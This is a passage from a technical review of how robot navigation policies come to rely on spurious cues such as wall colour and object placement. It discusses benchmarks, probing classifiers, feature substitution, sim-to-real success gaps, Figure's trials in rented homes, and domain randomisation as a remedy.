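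This is Gupta and colleagues' judgement. They do not report how often robots trained on the old episodes went to cluttered rooms, or compare those robots with ones trained on the new episodes. One could test this by training a policy on each set of episodes and recording which room it enters first in homes where the only copy of the target is in a sparsely furnished room.

### Objects that lie where a user leaves them

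People's habits affect where they leave their belongings. In *User-Centric Object Navigation*, Wang, Zhu and Dong (2026) built a benchmark, UcON, that places objects according to such habits. It has 22 simulated homes, 489 kinds of object and about 22,600 habits, such as reading at meals. GPT-4 wrote the habits and proposed a matching object position for each, and the simulator rejected physically impossible positions. The 26 people who checked the results judged 98.5% of the habits feasible and 96.7% of the placements consistent with the habit.

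For each episode, the program picks 20 objects and moves them according to their habits. The robot has 300 steps to stop within 1 m of the target with the target in view, and it can open containers. It may also receive a list of several hundred habits, only a few of which concern the target, and some of which contradict each other. In one setting, a search program first picks out the habits most relevant to the target.

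| System | Object recognition | Success without habits | Success with selected habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGX with GPT-4 | Perfect | 25.1% | 30.6% |
| LGX with an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model | Perfect | 20.2% | 28.2% |
| LGX with the same LLaMA model | Ordinary detector | 16.2% | 19.5% |
| PixelNav with the same LLaMA model | Perfect | 16.9% | 20.5% |
| L3MVN | Perfect | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| VTN | Learned end to end | 2.1% | Not tested |
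| ZSON | Learned end to end | 1.0% | Not tested |

LGX and PixelNav use a language model to choose a direction, while VTN and ZSON map images directly to actions. Wang and colleagues conclude that all of these systems do worse on UcON than on other benchmarks, and they give the violation of common-sense placement as one of the main reasons. The comparison alone can't establish that placement is a main reason, because the benchmarks differ in other ways. VTN succeeded in 70% of AI2-THOR episodes in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but those episodes took place in single rooms with a short list of targets, whereas UcON has whole homes, hundreds of kinds of target and closed containers. Measuring how much of the difference comes from placement would require a run in the same 22 homes with everything in its usual place.

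The effect of the habits is better evidence, because the homes and the system stay the same. Knowing the habits added 5.5 points for LGX with GPT-4, so the system had lacked useful information about location. But a hint about location would also help in an ordinary home, and not every habit is unusual. In one of the benchmark's examples, the coffee beans are left next to the kettle. Even with perfect recognition and selected habits, the best system failed in more than two-thirds of episodes, which points to difficulties beyond wrong expectations. Wang and colleagues mention poor planning over several steps and no lasting memory of explored places.

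### PointNav agents in a rearranged apartment

An older result seems to suggest that layout matters little. In *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*, Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020) used six versions of one scanned apartment, with the same furniture and other contents in very different positions. They split the versions at random into two groups of three and trained several PointNav agents on each group. They then showed the agents' visual encoders the same images and measured how well one encoder's responses predicted another's.

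Wijmans and colleagues found that encoders trained on different arrangements differed no more than encoders trained on the same arrangements with different random seeds. An encoder from one group also worked well in the other group's apartments when the team froze it and trained only the rest of the policy.

This is good evidence that the encoders did not specialise in one arrangement of the furniture, but much weaker evidence about ObjectNav. *Stubborn* (2022), which describes an ObjectNav system, points out that a PointNav agent knows the distance and direction to its goal at every step. The agent has to find a way round the furniture, but it gains nothing from learning that kettles are in kitchens. An ObjectNav policy has to search for its goal, so learning where objects usually are can help it.

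The comparison also covers only the encoder, but later layers could hold what a policy has learned about where objects usually are. In the same study, Wijmans and colleagues trained ObjectNav agents on two separate sets of targets in one apartment, and again the encoders differed no more than random seeds would explain. Those agents had learned to go to different objects, so policies that behave differently can have similar encoders. EmbCLIP's encoder is frozen, so two EmbCLIP policies would score as identical on this measure even if one had learned to look for kettles in kitchens and the other in bedrooms.

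### A placement test with three arrangements

The studies so far either compare different homes or change several things at once. A more direct test keeps the home, target and starting points the same and moves only a few objects. Suppose the target is a kettle, and counts from the training homes show that it is usually found with plates and a chopping board.

| Arrangement | Kettle | Plates and chopping board |
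|---|---|---|
| Usual | Kitchen | Kitchen |
| Moved together | Bedroom | Bedroom |
| Moved alone | Bedroom | Kitchen |

The cooker, sink and fridge stay in the kitchen throughout, so that each room remains recognisable. Moving the kettle together with the objects usually found near it tests how strongly the policy associates the kettle with the kitchen. Moving the kettle alone is a deceptive change, because the objects left behind still suggest that the kettle is in its old place.

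| What the robot does | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Takes equally long in all three arrangements | The policy makes little use of usual placement |
| Searches the kitchen first, then finds the kettle in the bedroom | It uses a semantic prior sensibly |
| Keeps searching the kitchen until its steps run out, in both moved arrangements | It ties the kettle too strongly to the kitchen |
| Succeeds when everything moves together but much less often when the kettle moves alone | It depends on the companions to find or accept the kettle |
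| Stops beside the plates in the kitchen when the kettle has moved alone | It treats the companions as a sign of the target, which is a shortcut |

The tester should first check whether the policy recognises the target. In *Decide Before You Move* (2026), a system called PreNav searched for objects with access to the home's full furniture layout and succeeded in 70.3% of 600 episodes. It detected the wrong target in 115 episodes, and in 72 of those the robot stopped at an object it had mistaken for the target. Such a stop could look like a placement shortcut, so the tester should choose companion objects that look nothing like the target. The robot should then start in the bedroom with the kettle in plain view, once with the companions beside the kettle and once without them. If it drives past the kettle only when the companions are missing, the policy needs them even to accept a visible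 target.

The kettle should stand at the same height in both rooms, and the two rooms should be equally far from the starting point. In half of the homes, the unusual room should be the living room instead of the bedroom. The policy's memory has to be empty at the start of each episode. *Lifelong small-object navigation in changing object layouts* (2026) describes a benchmark that moves objects between episodes to see whether a robot goes back to where it last found them. Such a return comes from memory of that home, so it isn't evidence of what the policy learned in training.

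To measure how much a policy gains from knowing where objects usually are, the tester needs to compare it with a robot that lacks this knowledge, such as one using a coverage planner, which explores a home systematically regardless of the target. *Learning Semantic Priorities for Autonomous Target Search* (2026) makes this comparison for a search method that learns which areas to try first. The method's advantage shrank when the target was a toilet in one of three bathrooms, because the type of room no longer pointed to a single place. The test therefore needs targets that usually belong in one particular room.

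Suppose the coverage planner travels 14 m on average wherever the kettle is, while the policy travels 8 m when the kettle is in the kitchen and 20 m when it is in the bedroom. The policy travels 6 m less than the planner in the first case and 6 m more in the second, so it travels less on average if the kettle is in the kitchen in more than half of the homes where the policy will be used. If some episodes fail, the tester should compare steps instead of metres and count each failure as the full step limit. Otherwise a policy that stops early on the hardest searches would appear efficient.

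## Finding where in the policy the reliance lies

When a robot looking for a fridge drives into a red bedroom and stops there, we can tell that it follows colour but not which part of the policy is at fault. The visual encoder may produce nearly the same output for a red bedroom as for a red kitchen. Or the output may distinguish the two rooms, but the layers trained after the encoder may have learned to use only the colour in it. The policy may also search correctly but stop in the wrong place because it mistakes a wardrobe for a fridge. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by training a classifier on the encoder's output, replacing that output, and scoring the search separately from the stop.

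### A room-type classifier on CLIP's features

To test whether the reliance on wall colour could be traced to CLIP, Hoftijzer and colleagues put the robot at random spots in one house, facing so that it could not see into another room. They saved 200 images for each of the nine combinations of room type and wall colour, and CLIP turned each image into 1,024 numbers. They then trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, to identify the room type from these numbers. All 600 training images showed the usual red kitchens, green bedrooms and blue living rooms. The test images came from the other six combinations.

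The team picked six example images by hand, three with objects that identify the room and three with only walls, floor and ceiling. They then gathered the images whose CLIP features were most similar to each example. These are the results for the images with objects:

| Room in the image | Named after its wall colour | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Green kitchen | 94.2% (as bedroom) | 5.8% |
| Green living room | 85.6% (as bedroom) | 14.4% |
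| Red bedroom | 85.4% (as kitchen) | 14.6% |
| Red living room | 61.5% (as kitchen) | 38.5% |
| Blue kitchen | 69.8% (as living room) | 30.2% |
| Blue bedroom | 92.6% (as living room) | 6.2% |

Overall accuracy was 16.8%, about half of what random guessing would give. On the images without objects, accuracy was 0% because the classifier labelled every room according to its colour.

Hoftijzer and colleagues conclude that CLIP's features encode the shortcut, but their experiment does not support so strong a conclusion because the classifier was trained on biased images. In those images, colour and furniture each always identified the room, so the classifier could label every one correctly from colour alone. Its errors show that colour is easy to read from the features, but not that the features lack information about room type.

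The table gives evidence that the features hold more than colour. Each image had three possible labels: the one suggested by the colour, the correct one, and a third that was wrong on both counts. If the features had held only colour, the answers that didn't follow colour should have been split between the other two labels. Instead, the classifier almost never gave the third label (1.2% of the time for blue bedrooms and never for the rest). A classifier trained on features altered to make colour less reliable also labelled half of the same test images correctly.

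The 0% result adds little because an image of bare surfaces is mostly paint, so a classifier that has learned the colours will almost inevitably rely on them.

EmbCLIP's CLIP encoder is frozen and was not trained on these painted houses, so the rule that red means kitchen must be in the layers that learned from the simulator's rewards. The encoder can only make colour more or less prominent. This argument doesn't apply to policies that also train their encoder. For those, the tester should run the classifier on the encoder from before and after navigation training.

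The experiment needs a second classifier, trained on all nine combinations so that colour no longer predicts the room, and tested in houses it has not seen. If it identifies rooms well, the encoder supplies the information the policy needs and the fault lies in a later part of the policy. If it still does badly, a different encoder may help. Hoftijzer and colleagues already had the images for one house, but the experiment needs several because a network can memorise a single house. The classifier should also use the features the policy receives, which are the 1,024 numbers for the open-world version of EmbCLIP and the 7-by-7 grid for the closed-world version.

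### Information that a policy has but does not use

Even a well-trained classifier shows only what information is available to a policy, not whether the policy uses it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested robot-arm policies by keeping the scene the same and changing the instruction to name another object within reach. In simulation, four policies went for the object in the original instruction in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Yet linear classifiers trained on two of these policies' internal representations of the instruction identified the newly named object almost perfectly.

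The classifiers read the part of the network where the words of the instruction come in, which makes their accuracy less surprising. Still, the result shows that a policy can carry information that has very little effect on what it does. The team also compared one policy before and after fine-tuning on robot data. Its representations of instructions were grouped by target object at first, but after fine-tuning the middle layers grouped them mainly by scene. A navigation policy that has learned to depend on decor might show a similar change, although Jiang, Cao and colleagues do not claim that the regrouping caused the failures.

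Failing to recover information from a policy's internal numbers can also be misleading. In the lighting study by Subedi and colleagues, linear regressions recovered the goal's position perfectly from the expert policy's internal numbers, but almost not at all from the numbers translated from image features. Yet when the researchers passed both sets through the expert's frozen action layer, the resulting steering directions agreed 84.3% of the time. The wheel speeds matched less closely, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.60, so the translation had lost something, but far less than the regressions suggested.

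The classifier's size also matters, because a large one can compute things that the policy's own layers could not. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), a study of robots that search for the place shown in a photograph, trained such networks on frozen encoders to estimate the goal's direction and distance. It kept each network at about 3 million parameters so that the encoders could be compared fairly.

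For EmbCLIP, the tester could train one balanced classifier to predict room type from CLIP's output and another to predict it from the 512 numbers in the policy's memory. If the first is accurate and the second is not, the trained layers have probably discarded room type, though the steering result leaves some doubt.

### Replacing the features: a study from 2020

Another way to examine the encoder's output is to train the policy on a different input instead and see what improves. The best-known example is *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhang, Tan and Bansal, 2020). Its policies, now outdated, moved between fixed viewpoints in Matterport3D buildings and used ResNet-152, an image encoder trained on labelled photographs. Later work improved results by replacing ResNet with CLIP, according to the survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation Today and Tomorrow*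 (2024). The diagnosis is still worth knowing because few later studies have been as methodical.

The policy in the study followed 56.1% of routes correctly in buildings it had trained in and 47.5% in new ones. Zhang, Tan and Bansal looked for the cause of this 8.6-point gap by elimination. They first found that the instructions for new buildings were at least as similar to the training instructions as those for familiar buildings. Among instructions of equal similarity, success was still higher in familiar buildings, so wording was not the main cause.

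Next, they trained the policy with zeros in place of the image features, leaving it only the instruction and the map of viewpoints. It succeeded on 38.5% of routes in familiar buildings and 41.0% in new ones. The drop in new buildings had disappeared, so the policy had not simply memorised the map. Image features raised the success rate by 17.6 points in familiar buildings (56.1 − 38.5) but only 6.5 in new ones (47.5 − 41.0).

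The team then split each training building in two, either by floor or by area, and trained the policy on one part only. With the split by area, success was 58.9% on routes that met a training route, 52.6% on routes in the unused part of the same buildings and 46.7% in new buildings. With the split by floor, the figures were 62.5%, 47.8% and 42.4%. In the unused parts, success also tended to fall with distance from the nearest training route. With the split by area, it fell from 56.3% at 5 to 13 m to 43.6% at 22 m or more.

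The proposed explanation is that the policy had learned the styles of particular buildings and of regions within them. The pattern fits, but upper floors also differ from ground floors in having bedrooms instead of kitchens, and the three groups of routes came from different numbers of buildings. Re-splitting shows that what the policy learned was local, but it cannot identify which visual property was responsible.

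The team replaced ResNet's 2,048 numbers per view and left the rest of the policy and its training unchanged. They tried four substitutes: ResNet's probabilities for 1,000 object labels, the areas covered by detected objects, the true areas of 42 categories such as wall and chair, and a small network's predictions of those 42 areas. The table gives success rates on the original routes (Room-to-Room) and on a related set called Room-for-Room. A negative gap means the policy did better in new buildings.

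| Features | Room-to-Room: familiar, new | Gap | Room-for-Room: familiar, new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 56.1%, 47.5% | 8.6 | 54.6%, 30.7% | 23.9 |
| Label probabilities | 47.1%, 48.2% | −1.1 | 28.7%, 28.9% | −0.2 |
| Detected objects | 55.9%, 50.0% | 5.9 | 48.8%, 32.0% | 16.8 |
| True category areas | 55.6%, 56.2% | −0.6 | 47.6%, 35.9% | 11.7 |
| Predicted category areas | 52.6%, 53.3% | −0.7 | 38.0%, 34.3% | 3.7 |

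Zhang, Tan and Bansal take this as evidence that low-level appearance in the ResNet features caused the gap. But the gap is a poor measure of success, because label probabilities closed it on both sets mainly by making the policy worse in familiar buildings. On Room-for-Room, they also made the policy slightly worse in new buildings. The category areas are more convincing because they raised success in new Room-to-Room buildings, by 8.7 points with true areas and 5.8 with predicted ones.

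The row for predicted areas is the most informative, because the small network computed those areas from the same ResNet features with which the original policy had performed poorly. The features therefore contained the information the policy needed in new buildings, but navigation training had not taught the policy to extract it. This agrees with what the room classifier's errors suggest about CLIP. Some of the gain may come from the small network's extra training labels, which the original policy did not have.

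It is less certain that appearance caused the gap. Cutting the input from 2,048 numbers to 42 removes colour and texture, but it also removes shape and fine detail, and it leaves the policy less to memorise. Compressing the ResNet features to 42 arbitrary combinations would help separate these explanations. If that closed the gap as much, the smaller input would explain the result as well as the removal of appearance does. The study also doesn't show whether colour, texture or lighting mattered most, because it removed all three at once.

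In *SOL-Nav*, Peng, Ma and Ma (2026) say that existing VLN methods generalise poorly when lighting or texture changes, and they replace image features with text. Their system divides each image into a grid and describes each cell by its object category, colour and distance. They report strong generalisation to unseen environments. However, replacing images with text removes a spurious cue only if the text omits it. These descriptions still name colours, so a policy trained on them in red kitchens could learn to rely on the word "red".

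### Separating the search from the stop

*StopWatch* examines the end of the episode. It starts from a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, trained to copy an expert program that explores a home systematically. In 3,000 episodes with kinds of target that had not been goals in training, the robot came within 0.25 m of a place that counted as reaching the target at some point in 76% of episodes, but succeeded in only 52%.

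To find the cause, *StopWatch* trained the policy again with a line of text added to each image. The text listed the objects in view and the distance to the target, both taken from the simulator's labels. The paper calls this information goal grounding.

| How the episode ended | Images only | Images and true text |
|---|---|---|
| Came close and stopped correctly | 1,569 | 2,679 |
| Came close, then stopped in the wrong place | 183 | 0 |
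| Came close but never stopped | 536 | 139 |
| Never came close and stopped elsewhere | 507 | 0 |
| Never came close and ran out of steps | 205 | 182 |

With the true text, success rose from 52% to 89%. *StopWatch* concludes that such policies explore well but fail to notice that the target is in view or to judge how far away it is. The counts partly support this. Only half of the 1,431 failures with images alone happened after the robot had come close to the target, and the true text also raised the share of episodes in which it came close, from 76% to 94%. If that share had stayed at 76% and only the stopping had improved, success would have reached about 73%. So a little over half of the 37-point gain came from better stopping, and the rest from reaching the target more often.

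There are two further reasons to treat 89% as an upper limit. First, the text reported distance in bands with an edge at exactly 0.25 m, the threshold for success, and no camera could mark that threshold so exactly. Second, the text came from the same labels that decide whether an episode succeeds. A robot using its camera may stop at a real but unlabelled bed and fail, while a robot reading the text will never be told about that bed. Such labelling errors are common. *StopWatch* removed 23% of these episodes after an audit, and *Think, Remember, Navigate* (2025) attributes 25% of another system's failures to incomplete labels.

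In a real home nobody supplies true text, so the researchers trained a separate perception model to write text from the camera images. On the audited episodes, success with unfamiliar targets rose from 63.6% without text to 69.6% with the model's text. True text raised it to 91.6%, a gain of 28 points rather than 6. LightNav-0 reached 60.8% on the same episodes. When a single model had to both write the text and choose the action, success dropped to 50.7%, lower than with no text.

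The failure counts in *StopWatch* show where a spurious cue could act, though the paper did not manipulate any cues. Of the final system's 703 failures, 241 were stops at which the perception model reported a target that was not in view. A model that had learned to expect kettles beside cookers might make this error in kitchens without a kettle. Checking whether the false reports cluster in rooms where the target usually belongs would test this explanation.

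Other systems fail in different proportions. *GG-Nav* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automatically sorted 277 ObjectNav failures. In 33% the target never came into view, in 44% it came into view but the policy never identified it, and in only 12% the robot stopped close to the target but outside the 0.25 m limit. These results support *StopWatch* on the importance of recognition, but not the idea that search is nearly solved. In *ScheNav* (2026), which gives the robot a sketched map of the home, 67.6% of failures ended without a correct stop even though the robot had detected the target. With weaker guidance, going to the wrong object became the main failure. The proportions depend on how much help the robot gets with the search, so they do not carry over from one system to another.

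A robot can recognise its target and still stop in the wrong place. *Ask to Evolve* (2026) reports that in every recorded failure, its robot identified the right target but stopped too far away. In one case, it stopped 0.73 m from a bookcase that a human guide had already confirmed, when the limit was 0.25 m.

In the painted houses, a tester can separate search from stopping without retraining the policy. The simulator ends the episode as soon as the target is visible within 1 m. If the policy chooses "done" anywhere else, the simulator carries out the policy's next most probable action instead. If deceptive recolouring still sends the robot to the wrong room first, colour guides the search. If the robot now finds the bed as quickly as it did with the original colours, the harm came from what it accepted as a bed. Colour can mislead both search and stopping, as with the robot that went to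 the green living room and stopped at the sofa.

### An order for the three methods

The cheapest method should come first, since its result determines whether the others are worth running.

1. **Separate the search from the stop.** This needs only the existing policy and the simulator's records. The mistake to avoid is blaming every wrong stop on poor recognition. A robot that follows colour into the wrong room and stops there produces the same entry in the records as one that mistakes a wardrobe for a fridge, so the tester has to compare the stops before and after the cue moves.
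2. **Train classifiers on the encoder's output.** This takes a few thousand images and little computing. It is most useful when colour guides the search, because it can show whether the encoder supplies a better sign of room type. The tempting error is to blame the encoder when a classifier trained on biased rooms follows the bias. With balanced training images, the opposite error becomes likely, which is to assume that the policy uses whatever the classifier can read.
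3. **Replace the features and retrain.** Every substitute needs its own training run, preferably several with different random seeds, and the result describes the new policies rather than the one under test. A tester may be tempted to treat a smaller gap between familiar and new homes as proof that the shortcut has gone. Success in the new homes has to rise as well, and the new policy has to pass the same deceptive changes that the old one failed.

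## What success in unseen homes does and does not show

Most claims that a navigation policy generalises rest on its success rate in homes it did not train in. This may be the only evidence available to someone who cannot run the policy, or cannot repaint the test homes, but it is easy to misread. A policy that relies heavily on a shortcut can still score well in unseen homes, and a steep fall in success, even on a real robot, can have causes unrelated to spurious cues.

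### How an average absorbs a shortcut

In the painted houses, EmbCLIP succeeded in 68% of episodes with the training colours and 30% after the target's room changed colour. Suppose someone tests that policy in a new set of homes, and the colours match the training homes in 90% of them. The average success rate is

$$0.9 \times 68\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 64.2\%$$

The policy's success rate falls by 38 percentage points wherever the cue fails, but its average falls by only 3.8 points, from 68% in the training homes to 64.2% in new ones. A reader who sees only the averages would reasonably call this good generalisation.

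The average can also rank policies in the wrong order. A second policy might ignore wall colour and succeed in 60% of homes of every kind. It would be twice as reliable as the first policy in the unusual homes, but if the colours match in more than 79% of the test homes, its average would be lower, and anyone choosing by average score would pick the policy that relies on wall colour.

The 90% figure is invented, but test homes often do share the training homes' correlations, either because the same generator's rules placed the objects or because homes in one region share builders, climate and furniture shops. Even careful evaluations have this limitation. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* trained policies on 72 scanned buildings, reported scores on 14 others and used a separate set to choose which saved copy of each policy to test. But all three sets come from the Gibson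 collection of scans, so any regularity that runs through the whole collection would appear in all of them.

A small test set may also miss the problem by chance. If each building has a 10% chance of breaking the cue, there is about a 23% chance (0.9^14) that none of 14 buildings will break it. The test then cannot reveal the shortcut, even with more episodes in the same buildings.

### Matched pairs and the worst group

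In composed homes, the best remedy is to test matched pairs. Each test home appears twice, once with the cue in its usual place and once with the cue moved, and the robot has the same target and starting point both times. These invented counts for 100 pairs reproduce the two measured rates:

| | Succeeds with the cue moved | Fails with the cue moved |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the usual cue | 26 | 42 |
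| Fails with the usual cue | 4 | 28 |

The 42 pairs in the top right are the episodes to watch, because the robot could do the task until the cue moved. The 4 pairs in the opposite corner give some idea of how often the outcome flips for other reasons. In this example, pairing slightly reduces the standard error of the 38-point difference, from 6.5 to 5.6 points. Its main advantage is that the two versions differ only in the cue, whereas homes that happen to have unusual colours may also be larger or more cluttered.

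Scanned and real homes are hard to alter, so the tester has to sort existing homes into those with the cue in the usual place, those without it, and those with it in the wrong room. The tester then reports the worst group's success rate beside the average. For the policy above, these are 30% in homes where the colours do not match and 64.2% overall.

The tester should fix the groups before seeing the results. If a policy's true success rate is 60% everywhere and the tester divides the results into 20 groups of 50 episodes, the lowest group will score about 47% on average by chance alone. The worst group should also include enough homes, since results from 100 episodes in two homes mostly reflect how the policy performs in those two homes.

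Neither method detects a cue that nobody thought to test. For example, a policy that relies on the shape of door handles will pass a paired test of wall colour, and the average will not show its weakness.

### Two systems in ten real scenes

On a physical robot, success can fall much further than 3.8 points. In an experiment accompanying their 2026 survey of vision-and-language navigation, Wang and colleagues ran two systems on a wheeled robot in ten places, including laboratories, libraries, cafés, homes and a garden. Each system attempted the same ten routes in each place, once per route.

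The RGB-only system was JanusVLN, which turns images from a single forward-facing camera directly into actions. The other, CLASH, is a hierarchical system that uses a 360-degree image to choose a nearby point, then relies on a conventional planner with a laser scanner to drive the robot there.

| | JanusVLN | CLASH |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the simulated benchmark | 61% | 66% |
| Success in the real scenes | 22% | 51% |
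| Came close to the goal at some point | 27% | 67% |
| Collided with something | 51% | 7% |
| Success on 20 instructions that state an intention | 25% | 35% |
| Success on 10 instructions that involve turning back | 20% | 0% |

The simulated and real figures come from different tests. Thirty of the 100 real instructions were harder than the usual step-by-step instructions. Some stated an intention, such as "I'm feeling tired. Take me to the bed", and others told the robot to go somewhere and return. On the other 70, JanusVLN succeeded 15 times (21%) and CLASH 44 times (63%). CLASH therefore did nearly as well on ordinary instructions as in simulation. The harder instructions account for most of its 15-point fall, but none of JanusVLN's 39-point fall.

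Collisions matter more for JanusVLN. Wang and colleagues ended an episode as soon as the robot hit something, which happened 51 times. If those episodes would otherwise have succeeded as often as the remaining 49, JanusVLN's success rate would have been about 45%. This estimate is rough, because the routes with collisions may have been harder in other ways, but it suggests that collisions could explain more than half of the fall.

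Wang and colleagues attribute the collisions to several weaknesses. The robot's forward camera loses sight of an obstacle as the robot gets close, and the policy does not remember it. Simulated training routes also tend to pass close to furniture, so the policy learns little from them about keeping a safe distance. These weaknesses could explain the collisions without a spurious cue, although a policy could in principle have learned to recognise free floor by its texture.

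There are many other possible causes. The real camera may be at a different height from the simulated one, and its images contain motion blur, lens flare and sensor noise. Wheels slip, and the robot takes time to respond to a command. CLASH also had better sensors than JanusVLN, and Wang and colleagues warn that their comparison does not isolate the effect of CLASH's hierarchical design.

Simulated buildings for this task are mostly homes, so a policy that relied on household decor might do better in real homes than in cafés or laboratories. Wang and colleagues saw no pronounced advantage in homes, but they ran each system for only ten episodes per scene. A success rate of 22% over ten episodes has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

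### Six homes and a digital twin

An older ObjectNav experiment produced an even larger fall. *Navigating to objects in the real world* (Gervet, 2023) describes tests of three systems in six unseen real homes. The robot had a colour camera and a depth camera, and could take at most 200 actions.

| System | Simulation | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end: one network turns images into actions | 77% | 23% |
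| Modular: a learned policy chooses where to explore on a map of labelled objects | 81% | 90% |
| Classical: the robot explores the nearest unknown area | 78% | 80% |

The three systems scored within four points of each other in simulation, so their simulated scores did not predict how they would perform in the real homes.

To find out why the end-to-end policy failed, Gervet's team rebuilt one of the homes in the simulator and ran identical episodes in both. An object-labelling network trained on real photographs did much worse on simulated images, and one trained on simulated images did much worse on real ones. The team infers that a policy trained on simulated images would also do worse on real ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from a different network.

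The twin and the real home form a kind of matched pair. Their images differ in many ways at once, including noise, lighting and flaws in the 3D model, but the decor is nearly the same. If the end-to-end policy had learned to look for tiled floors, for example, the tiles would be in the same room in both versions. A mismatch between this home's decor and that of the training homes therefore cannot explain much of any difference in the policy's success between the twin and the real home.

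A tester could therefore use a twin to separate the causes of a fall in success, by measuring the same policy in ordinary simulated homes, in the twin and in the real home. A drop between the ordinary simulated homes and the twin would come from the particular home, including its layout and any misleading cues. A further drop between the twin and the real home would come from the camera, the robot's movement and other differences between simulation and reality. The tester could then repaint the twin to measure how much of the first drop is due to colour.

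The end-to-end robot often collided, went back to places it had already searched and failed to stop at targets in plain view. None of these errors points to a spurious cue in particular, and Gervet does not count how often the robot stopped in the wrong room.

A simulated score can also be too low. The modular system failed in 19% of simulated episodes, mostly because of flaws in the scanned homes. Visual flaws caused failures in 10% of episodes and physical flaws in 5%. Real homes don't have these flaws, and most of the system's failures there came from depth sensor errors. The difference between simulated and real success rates therefore reflects some problems that occur only in real homes and others that occur only in simulation.

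### A simulator setting that costs 30 points

Some of the drop in success on a real robot may come from how it moves rather than what it sees. One possible cause is the simulator setting that lets a robot slide along a wall after a collision. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* shows how much this setting matters when a robot has to find the place shown in a photograph. The table compares a small network trained from scratch with DEBiT, a larger network whose encoder had already learned to judge where one picture was taken relative to another.

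| Sliding in training and test | Small network | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed in both | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Allowed in training, forbidden in the test | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Forbidden in both | 31.7% | 81.7% |

The middle row comes closest to moving a policy trained with sliding onto a real robot. Success fell by 29 points for the small network and 31 for DEBiT, although the buildings and their rendering stayed the same. Most of the episodes that timed out ended far from the goal because the robot was stuck. The policies had come to depend on one of the simulator's movement rules rather than a visual cue.

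In the bottom row, DEBiT recovered most of its success when it trained without sliding, while the small network did worse than before. The researchers suggest that the small network got stuck so often in training that it rarely saw the goal, and so learned little about comparing the photograph with the camera image. Changing the rules of movement can thus affect which visual skills a policy learns.

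These numbers do not apply directly to the real-robot experiments, which used other tasks and policies. But they show that a score can fall by 30 points with no change in appearance. A reader should check whether the simulator allowed sliding before blaming decor for a real robot's lower score.

### How much of the gap spurious cues explain

The share of these drops in success that is due to spurious cues is unknown, because none of the comparisons changed one cue and kept everything else the same. For JanusVLN and the end-to-end ObjectNav policy, the share could be close to zero or substantial.

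To measure it, an experimenter would need at least four success rates: in simulation and in a real home, each with the cue in its usual place and with the cue moved. In a real home, coloured sheets over the walls or a different arrangement of lamps would be enough. Suppose the results were as follows:

| | Usual cue | Cue moved |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 68% | 30% |
| Real home | 35% | 15% |

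Success falls by 53 percentage points between simulation with the cue in its usual place and a real home with the cue moved. Moving the cue accounts for 38 of those points if its effect is measured in simulation, but only 20 if it is measured in the real home, because the robot already fails often there for other reasons. Both calculations are correct, so the cue has no single share of the fall. The experimenter should publish the success rates for both simulation and the real home, with the cue in its usual place and with it moved.

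### Figure's test in thirty homes

In September 2026, Adcock (2026), chief executive of the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, announced that the company had rented 30 unfamiliar homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test a robot without any new training. The robot, which ran the Helix 2.5 model, had to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. It completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A policy with the same design and task training, but without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, completed 9%. These results are the company's own and, according to Gulf News, have not yet had independent peer review.

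The test was stricter than many demonstrations. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance, used one unchanged version of the model for each task and gave no credit for partly finished work. The toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the task training data. These conditions partly address Epoch AI's warning against assuming that a robot's skills transfer to new settings unless someone has shown that they do.

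If the figures are accurate, the comparison is good evidence that broad pretraining helps a robot work in new homes, but it doesn't show why. For every 1,000 hours of recordings, Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 116 different environments, 373 tasks and 1,146 handled objects. That variety could have weakened accidental links between tasks and decor. Pretraining could also have taught the robot to grasp cloth or keep its balance, which would raise its success rate even if it relied on spurious cues as much as before.

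Testing both policies in the places where Figure collected the task data would help separate these explanations. If the policy without pretraining also fails there, it never learned the chores properly. If it succeeds there but fails in the 30 homes, pretraining mainly helped the skills transfer. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate that Figure's previous model had achieved at a single site where it had trained. But that model had different pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much Helix 2.5's own success rate drops in a new home.

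The chores also combine navigation with handling objects. NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行* reports success rates of 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys, so the result for tidying was well below the average. Tidying counted as a success only if the robot put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket. If success with each of 14 toys were independent of the others, a 40% success rate would correspond to about 94% per toy. We can't tell from the score whether the robot failed to find the remaining toys or dropped them.

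Figure did not change individual cues, and homes in one region may share many of them. If a cue held in 90% of the 30 homes, it would fail in about three, which account for roughly 42 trials. A 38-point drop in the success rate in those three homes would lower the overall rate by only about 4 points. Results for each home, with photographs of the rooms, would at least let others look for homes where a cue fails and success drops.

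## Reducing reliance on spurious cues

If a test shows that a policy relies on wall colour, the remedy depends on what the developer can change. A developer who can edit the simulator can vary the wall colour so that it no longer predicts the target. If the training homes are scans, altering the images or the encoder's output is easier. A developer who can redesign the policy can remove colour from its input. Most studies of these remedies report success in new homes, but few check whether the policy still relies on the cue.

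### Breaking the link in the simulator

Domain randomisation varies the look of the training homes at random. In the painted houses, each of the three room types had its own colour, so only three pairs of room and colour ever occurred. If the simulator picks each room's colour independently, there are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, each with a probability of 1/9. The probability that a red room is a kitchen is then

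$$P(\text{kitchen} \mid \text{red}) = \frac{1/9}{1/3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

which is the same as for a room of any other colour. Following red walls no longer helps the policy find the fridge.

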